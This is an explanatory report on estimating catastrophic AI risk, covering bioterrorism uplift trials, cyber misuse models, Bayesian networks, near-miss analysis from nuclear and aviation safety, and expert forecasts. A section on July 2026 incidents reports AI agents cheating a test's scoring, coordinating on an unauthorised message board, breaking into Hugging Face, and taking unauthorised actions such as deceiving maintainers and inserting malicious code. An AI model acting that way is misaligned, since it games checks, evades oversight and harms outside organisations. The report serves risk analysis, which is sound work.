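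The panel's view of the danger changed only slightly after it learned the real results. Beforehand, the median forecast was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

The panel also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did. The median forecast of an outbreak was then 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the risk. This makes sense if novices account for only part of the danger. Suppose their share of the original 0.3% is x, and a fivefold uplift multiplies only that share. Then

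0.3% + 4x = 0.7%, so x = 0.1%

On this reading, about a third of the risk comes from people like the trial's participants. The rest comes from skilled attackers and from laboratory accidents, which FRI's definition includes. A group's medians don't have to add up this way, but the calculation shows why it would be wrong to multiply the total risk by a measured uplift.

An earlier FRI study asked about more kinds of AI ability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how it would change if AI reached each of 13 levels of ability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the experts' median answers included these:

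| Situation | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were stronger protection against attempts to bypass an AI model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that together these would remove nearly 90% of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. But screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so part of the benefit may come from reducing the original 0.3%.

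Most participants expected AI to match the best team on the virology test only after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The participants had judged that this would raise the risk fivefold, so their answers, taken literally, then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet the panel that forecast the laboratory trial later that year still gave a median of 0.3%. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so their estimates are not strictly comparable. People who imagine AI reaching a milestone years early may also assume that much else has changed, and so be less alarmed when only the test score changes.

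### Multiplying the stages of an attack

Both FRI studies asked people directly for the chance of an epidemic. Another approach is to divide an attack into stages, estimate each one and multiply. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each, given success so far. The chance of completing all five is

0.5⁵ = 3.1%

If AI raises the chance of success at each of the five stages from 50% to 60%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.5⁵ = 3.1% to 0.6⁵ = 7.8%, which is about two and a half times as high.

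Annual damage also depends on how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, and how much a successful attack costs:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so that about 3.1% of attempts succeed. With 100 attackers, ten attempts each a year and $1 million in damage per success, the expected damage is about $31 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 60%, and also increases the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success by a fifth each, these eight modest changes together raise the expected damage to about $134 million a year, more than four times as much.

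This multiplication fails if the stages share a cause, as the backup pumps did. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that a new AI model is good at hacking. If it is, attackers using it succeed at each stage 80% of the time, and if it isn't, 20%. The average for every stage is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is

½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ = 16.4%,

more than five times the 3.1% found by multiplying the averages. Jackson and colleagues think real AI abilities are probably linked in this way, since a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at helping it avoid detection too.

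The laboratory trial illustrates a related mistake, which is to multiply the uplift for single tasks to get the uplift for completing them all. Doing so with the estimated uplift of 1.42 for the three core tasks would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, but Hong and colleagues estimated from their statistical model that the uplift for completing all three was only 1.32. The tasks differed in difficulty, and most people who managed the hardest one would probably have managed the others anyway, so help with the easier tasks made little difference to the number who completed all three.

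In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied this approach to epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. He multiplied six inputs: the number of people with relevant education, the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. He drew on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews, but the final figures were his own judgments.

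He estimated a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped attackers plan, the chance would rise to about 1%, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it.

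Righetti had defined the condition as something a randomised trial could detect, and he was later a senior author of the laboratory trial. The trial's data are compatible with an increase of up to about 7 percentage points in the share of people completing the core tasks, less than the 10 points he specified. This is some evidence that mid-2025 models had not met his condition. But the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza, and most participants hadn't yet graduated.

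### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime provides more data than bioterrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents risk models that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built from this data for the research organisation SaferAI. The models cover nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, the researchers first estimated the annual damage without AI, using police and industry reports, past cases and advice from a specialist.

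The researchers then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They measured AI ability by performance on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts imagined an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimated what attackers could do with it. Each estimate came with a range, and the researchers drew thousands of random values from these ranges to calculate the overall uncertainty.

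This takes a lot of expert time. For one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, each expert had to make 50 estimates, twice. The researchers invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the main results across all nine scenarios, they instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and asked one human specialist to check for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Phishing had the largest increase. The estimates were higher still under the assumption that AI could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor dominated, and there was no consistent sign that AI helped weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

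That caution is justified, partly because neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or money. Phishing depends on social engineering, so the scenario with the largest increase in the results is also the one the benchmarks cover least well.

The simulated experts are another weakness. In the one scenario that humans also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be about 37 times too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was much larger than the simulated experts', by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons.

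The use of simulated experts may also explain why estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowers the average when losses have a heavy tail. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. Replacing this with a range of $1 million to $3 million cuts the average by about two-thirds, even without any reason to expect less damage.

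Each of these estimates is a mixture of measurement and judgment:

| Estimate | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | success with and without AI | none, apart from the choice of statistical model |
| Epidemic forecasts (Williams and colleagues) | AI's score on the virology test | risk at each level of AI ability, effect of safeguards |
| Epidemic model (Righetti) | past attacks and comparable events, as background | all six inputs |
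| Cyberattack models (Murray and colleagues) | benchmark scores, some crime data | what each score means for attackers and damage |

In every row after the first, the step from what AI can do to how much harm follows is a judgment.

### Bayesian networks and bands

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. It can include a shared cause, which simply multiplying the probabilities leaves out. In the hacking example, the AI model's ability would be one point, with arrows to all five stages. If a test raised the chance that the model is good at hacking from 50% to 80%, the network would update the probability of every stage, and the chance of a complete attack would rise from 16.4% to 26.2%.

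Murray and colleagues use such a network to link benchmark scores to each step of an attack. They also ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the step before. This is enough if an attacker can complete a step only after completing all the earlier ones, but they note that attacks don't always follow a fixed order. In the hacking example, an analyst who left out the AI model's ability and based each step's chance only on the previous step would get 10.7% instead of 16.4%.

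In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using the networks more broadly, to decide when an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. They combine benchmark results, tests by simulated attackers and information about real threats, rather than following one attack from start to finish. Their worked example is phishing. The networks can also include defences, so an analyst can see how much a better spam filter would offset a better phishing tool.

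The number of estimates grows quickly, however. If a quantity depends on five yes-or-no variables, experts must supply a probability for each of 32 combinations. With ten variables, there are 1,024 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, put more effort into finding hazards and ask for less precision. Assessors using their framework, PRA for AI, examine an AI system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, write down their evidence and assumptions, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the data on new and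 rare events can't support a more exact figure.

The top of Righetti's 90% interval for an AI-assisted epidemic is more than 80 times the bottom, so a band covering a factor of ten would be narrower than his uncertainty. But bands can also hide changes that matter. The 3.1% and 7.8% in the five-stage example would both fall between 1% and 10%, so the report would not show that AI had made an attack two and a half times as likely to succeed. Combining bands also increases the uncertainty. If the yearly likelihood is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and the loss is between $1 billion and $10 billion, the expected loss is between $100,000 and $10 million a year.

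Bands are therefore better for a first search across many hazards, and networks are better for a few well-studied hazards where someone has to choose between defences. Cybercrime may have enough data for a network. For loss of control over AI systems, most of the probabilities in a network would be guesses, and the diagram could make them look better supported than they are.

### Missing scenarios and missing outcomes

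Righetti left out attacks by states, and the nine cyber models were chosen from a much larger set. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such problems. They suggest that many current models may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough to compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

A partial model gives a lower bound on risk only if it does not overestimate the scenarios it includes. If nine scenarios account for half the true risk but each estimate is four times too high, the total will be twice the true figure, and adding scenarios would increase the error.

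Checking for such errors is difficult because the catastrophes haven't happened. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods. Developers of AI risk models can instead test how much the result changes when they vary an input, and whether the same inputs stay the most important. These checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. Using AI models as experts adds another problem, because the tool producing the estimate resembles the technology being assessed.

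Participants in the workshop also considered checking one part of a model at a time, and the laboratory trial shows how useful that can be. An analyst who had used the forecasters' median of 27% for the success rate of novices with AI would have set that rate about five times too high. Participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions. A policymaker can still use models that give different estimates of the total damage if the same safeguard helps most in all of them.

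Even an accurate model can soon be out of date because attackers and defenders adapt to each other, sometimes during a single attack. The participants preferred to update models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than at fixed dates. They also doubted that there was enough money and staff to keep up.

### Whether breaking the question down helps

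Supporters of these models expect that dividing a hard question into easier ones will give a better answer than estimating the final probability directly, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose a model multiplies five inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. If all five err in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of ten would be less accurate than the model in the first case but more accurate in the second.

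Breaking the question into parts improves accuracy only if people can judge the parts considerably better than the whole, and if their errors aren't all in the same direction. The trial is discouraging because forecasters were wrong by a factor of five about a single, clearly defined success rate. Their forecasts were too high for both groups, and the experts who knew most about viruses overestimated the most.

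No one seems to have directly tested the two approaches for AI risk. Righetti's multiplied estimates are similar in size to FRI's direct ones. Without advanced AI, his is 0.15% and FRI's is 0.3%. With it, they are roughly 1% and 1.25% to 1.5%, respectively. But FRI counted accidents and every kind of attacker, while Righetti counted only individuals and very small groups. He also used data from a forecasting survey and co-wrote the FRI study, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

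The stronger reason to break the question down is that it shows where people disagree. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 5%, the totals don't show whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the difficulty of the laboratory work. Separate estimates show this, and the result of a new trial can replace one of the guesses. Direct forecasts can also change with new evidence, but they don't show why 30 of FRI's 65 forecasters made no change after a result that surprised most of the panel.

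Researchers could also test accuracy with questions that will soon have answers. They could randomly assign forecasters to estimate next year's ransomware losses either directly or by multiplying their estimates of the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage per successful attack, and then see which group came closer.

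## What near misses say about disasters

A near miss is an event that completed part of the path to a disaster and then stopped. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so analysts can sometimes count them when the disaster itself has never occurred. To turn the count into a rate of disasters, they also need to know how often a near miss would go the rest of the way:

Disaster rate = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

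If there are ten near misses a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, there will be one disaster a century on average. A decade of observation would produce about 100 near misses and probably no disasters. The rate of near misses is therefore easy to measure, but the chance that one becomes a disaster usually has to be estimated with a model.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

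Lewis and colleagues recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse partial accidents this way, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts start with a computer model of the plant, built from fault trees and event trees. They mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, then calculate the chance that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the reactor core to be damaged.

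In the earlier example of a plant with two backup pumps, each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, a leak that occurs while both pumps are in order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. If the first pump then fails to start, the chance rises to 1 in 100. But if the pumps share a power supply, the second is much more likely to fail if the first does, and the chance rises to 0.001081 ÷ 0.01, or about 11%.

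An event can also count as a near miss without a leak. Suppose one pump is broken for three months before anyone notices. The plant has 0.1 leaks a year, and the other pump has a 0.01 chance of failing to stop a leak, so the chance of an unstopped leak in those three months is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.01, or 1 in 4,000. Nearly all of that is extra risk from the broken pump.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls an event a precursor if its probability of core damage is at least about 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. An initial screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had described in an event report.

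The programme identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of near misses is a poor guide to how dangerous a period was.

### What the scores add up to

Adding the probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect. The NRC lists 28 significant precursors from June 1973 until the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Their probabilities add up to about 0.91, compared with the one accident that happened.

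That agreement is partly luck, because an expected number of 0.91 gives only a 37% chance of exactly one accident. The analysts also did the scoring after Three Mile Island, when they knew what to look for. Two events account for 0.7 of the 0.91. The NRC rates the 1975 Browns Ferry fire at 40% and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, in California, at 30%.

A total of 0.91 accidents over the roughly 440 reactor-years of US operation up to then is a rate of about 1 in 480 per reactor-year, some 40 times the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study. The later US record of one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years suggests that plants became safer, that the scores were too high, or both.

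### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off the water to one of its steam generators. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* reports that pressure in the reactor rose and that a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open. Cooling water escaped, and according to Hendrie, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

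The operators' instrument showed the water level rising in one tank even though the reactor was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind it.

Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, in a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made the same mistake with the emergency cooling, but the leak lasted more than two hours. The two events were almost identical at the start, according to the introduction to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), an article by the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse.

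The NRC rates the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, tied for the lowest score among the 28. Core damage would have required the operators to fail to close the second valve as well, and the plant was running at only 9% of full power, so its fuel was producing much less heat. In an internal memo quoted in the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox called damage at full power "quite possible, perhaps probable".

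A score of 1 in 1,000 may be right for what happened that night but far too low for the next event of the same kind. Suppose half of all such failures happen at low power, where the chance of core damage is 1 in 1,000, and half at full power, where it is 50%. The average chance of core damage is then about 25%, or about 250 times the score for a low-power failure.

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also recognised the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but this did not lead to any instructions either. The commission found that the NRC collected vast amounts of information about how plants were running but had no systematic way to look for patterns in it.

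### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018 killed all 189 people on board. It was also a warning about the rest of the fleet. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the crew could not regain control.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. Under the FAA's limits, a major failure may be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also didn't apply, so the software could depend on one sensor. Boeing chose this classification because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it, but the pilot manual didn't mention MCAS, according to Good Morning America. The House Transportation Committee's final report describes a 10-second test scenario that Boeing's test pilot considered catastrophic.

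Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to respond when the nose goes down without a command. The directive did not name MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). On 3 December, the FAA completed a risk analysis that projected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019).

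The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that December that the analysis had shown an "unacceptable level of risk", but that the agency had started taking action. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that comparable analyses of other aircraft had projected ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the 737 MAX.

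The projection looks less urgent over a few months than over 45 years. It works out to one accident per 14,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, if about 350 aircraft were flying that winter, the chance of another crash during the 14 weeks before the second crash was about 1 in 150. An official who trusted the analysis could have believed there was time to wait for the new software.

AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 could react successfully within 10 seconds. This assumption was the weak point. If the true figure had been 50 in 100, and accidents rose in proportion, the chance of a crash in those 14 weeks would have been about 28%.

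Experience already gave some reason to doubt the 99% figure. Indonesian investigators found that the same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that the crew had landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. So one of the first two crews known to have faced the fault had lost control. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of that would be about 2%. Other crews might have recovered without anyone hearing of it, but the FAA would have needed to know of many such cases to justify 99%.

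In 2022 the US National Academies recommended changes to how the FAA analyzes risk. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* quotes a critic who complained that the FAA had refused to discuss with the reviewers the data it had used for the 737 MAX.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

At Davis-Besse and on the 737 MAX, the earlier event had the same cause as the later one. Many safety programmes go further and treat small accidents of any kind as a sign of large ones to come. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, who wrote in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. His original records have not survived, so nobody can check how he arrived at the ratio.

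Such a ratio can differ a lot between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo's cars have had about 61 injury crashes for each one that killed or seriously injured someone, while the benchmark for human drivers is about 18. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three. Software changes which crashes happen as well as how many, so a ratio from one kind of driver can't be applied to the other.

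Small accidents can also become rarer while a larger danger grows. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions. Most workplace injuries come from falls, lifting and vehicles, which have little to do with the pressure in a fuel tank.

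Suppose a refinery has two small gas leaks and 100 falls causing minor injuries each year, and that 1 gas leak in 100 causes an explosion. A campaign that halves the number of falls reduces small accidents by 49% but leaves the chance of an explosion at 2% a year. Repairing the cause of the leaks reduces small accidents by only 2% but removes the chance of an explosion. A small accident is useful evidence about a large one if the fault that caused it could also cause the large one when left unrepaired or in worse circumstances.

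### One decisive event or many smaller harms

All of this assumes that a disaster is a single event with a path leading up to it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions that assumption for AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Her "decisive" catastrophe is the usual one, in which a very powerful AI system causes human extinction or irreversible collapse in one event. In her "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller harms that are not existential on their own, of the kind usually discussed as ethical or social risks of AI, add up until they pass a critical threshold.

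This distinction affects how to interpret a small harm. A wave of AI-written fraud is a useful warning of a decisive catastrophe only if the two share some steps. If the catastrophe is accumulative, the fraud is already part of it, because it wears down the trust people would need to deal with the next problem.

The NRC's method can't detect the second kind. It treats each near miss as finished once the plant has made repairs, so the next one starts with the plant in the same condition. Suppose instead that a society suffers 100 units of damage a year to its institutions and repairs 90, and that it breaks down after 200 units of unrepaired damage. It will break down in 20 years, although none of the individual harms was a near miss. If it repairs only 80 units a year, it will break down in ten. To predict the breakdown, an analyst would have to measure the unrepaired damage, which no incident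 database records.

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because nobody knows where the threshold for collapse is, or whether there is one. Societies have absorbed much fraud, propaganda and unemployment without collapsing. A slow process also gives people time to notice and respond, which a sudden one may not. But damage to the press, the courts or elections may weaken people's ability to respond.

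### The agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that can take actions with a computer, such as running programs and visiting websites. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account of the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

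Two outside organisations released an investigation the same day: METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concludes that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the board. The agents had found a way to cheat on their test and were working out how to get the scoring program to accept it.

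This was more than a near miss for Hugging Face, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how often such episodes lead to larger disasters. OpenAI's agents do a great deal of other work, and outsiders don't know how often similar episodes began and stopped. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to have enough access to find out how often such incidents happened during training. The 1,200 agents can't be counted as separate trials because they shared plans.

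For the second incident, the total number of runs is known. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models. In ten of these runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI (2026). There were 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive people who maintain software and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone, according to *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

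Ten bad runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. But one model was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, so the average describes none of the models well. If each model had about 17 runs and this one accounted for eight of the ten bad ones, its rate would be 47%, and the other six would have a combined rate of about 2%.

The 8.2% also depends on how AISI set up the test. AISI switched off some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full abilities, and deliberately gave the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there (Pinsent Masons). The task itself was a hacking challenge. Neither of the two models responsible is on sale in the form AISI tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI asks readers to interpret the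 incident "with caution and nuance".

The rate is therefore an estimate of

P(unauthorised action | these models, hacking task, internet access, some safeguards off, no explicit prohibition)

The probability is presumably far lower for someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday, and it could be far higher for a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards and wants it to attack strangers. Davis-Besse happened in conditions that made the outcome milder than it would usually have been, while AISI chose conditions that made bad behaviour more likely. An analyst has to ask how often each set of conditions occurs before using either result elsewhere.

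### The steps nobody has estimated

For either incident to become a catastrophe, an agent's attack would have to succeed, and people would have to miss it or fail to stop it in time. The agents would also have to gain enough access or resources to do damage on a very large scale, and people would have to be unable to repair that damage.

There is a little evidence about the first two. None of AISI's 19 actions succeeded. If they were independent attempts, an exact version of the rule of three would put the success rate below 15%. But they came from only ten runs, and the attack on Hugging Face did succeed. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier.

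Nobody has measured the probability of the last two steps. If each of the four steps has an even chance, given the ones before it, an unauthorised action leads to catastrophe 1 time in 16. If each has a 1-in-100 chance, it does so 1 time in 100 million. Repeating AISI's test 10,000 times would make the 8.2% figure very precise but would not narrow this range.

Developers and governments have nothing like the NRC's plant models for AI agents, so any score they gave the July incidents would mostly reflect their opinions about the missing steps between those incidents and a disaster. The incidents are stronger evidence for one part of the path, that AI agents will sometimes attack real organisations without instructions to do so. Before July, someone could reasonably have doubted this.

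### What survivors can observe

Nobody can observe their own extinction, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in the dispute over particle colliders. This weakens the evidence some people would cite against the risk, which is that no AI catastrophe has happened and humanity has a long record of surviving new technologies.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of an asteroid strike, and each strike had a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet, asteroids would strike about 500 planets and wipe out the inhabitants of about 450. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50 would have a strike in their history. Survivors who estimated the chance of a strike from this record would put it at 9%, when it was really 50%. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the *anthropic shadow* in 2010.

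Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that the shadow biases the estimate of someone who reasons correctly. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no strikes initially think the chance of a strike was equally likely to be 50% or 5%. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 would have no strike if the chance were 50%, and 950 if it were 5%. The clean record therefore favours the lower figure by 1.9 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 66%.

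Someone who believes in the shadow compares only planets with survivors. Of those, 91% have a clean record if the risk is 50%, and 99.5% do if it is 5%. A clean record is therefore only 1.09 times as likely at the lower risk, and it raises the probability that the lower figure is right to just 52%.

The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after every member of a firing squad has missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. This example supports the critics of the anthropic shadow, who think survival can count as evidence. A defender can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots and could wonder whether he would survive, while no human existed beforehand to wonder whether the species would appear.

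The anthropic shadow matters only for events that could leave no observers. It doesn't hide a pandemic that kills a million people or a cyberattack that closes hospitals. It also hides near misses much less than it hides complete disasters. If each near miss has a 1-in-100 chance of killing everyone, about 90% of worlds with ten near misses survive them, and the survivors can count nearly all the near misses that occurred.

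For advanced AI, the short record is a bigger limitation than the anthropic shadow. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, three years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

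## Expert judgement and forecasts

The record of advanced AI is too short to establish how likely a catastrophe is, so researchers have asked experts and forecasters how likely they think one is. Their answers vary enormously, and people disagree about whether governments should use them.

### Estimates of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 170 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in the risks under discussion. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. One of the 59 questions was how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100.

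The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants in the tournament could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports these figures and calls the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, but rejects the estimates.

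FRI later compared a "concerned" group, which put the chance of extinction at 25%, with a "skeptical" group, which put it at 0.1%. Lohn reports that the concerned group gave weight to cases where a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The skeptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps.

| Who answered | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
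|---|---|
| "Concerned" group | 25% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| "Skeptical" group | 0.1% |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million |

The two answers from college graduates come from surveys that FRI ran alongside the tournament. In the second survey, FRI gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate was 600,000 times lower than in the first survey. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards numbers they have just seen. The lightning example may have pulled the estimates down, but asking for a percentage may also push them up, because people rarely think in percentages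 below 1. Specialists may be harder to influence, but they also gave percentages, so the format may have raised their estimates too.

The wording of a question matters as well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that gave each participant one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked for the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause this outcome, and the third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause this outcome, so a consistent person wouldn't give the second question a higher probability than the first. But the survey couldn't show whether individuals were consistent, because each person saw only one question.

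### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms over a shorter period. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

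Assuming governments and companies take no new measures, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Even with practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimate was at least 5% for every risk.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

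1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

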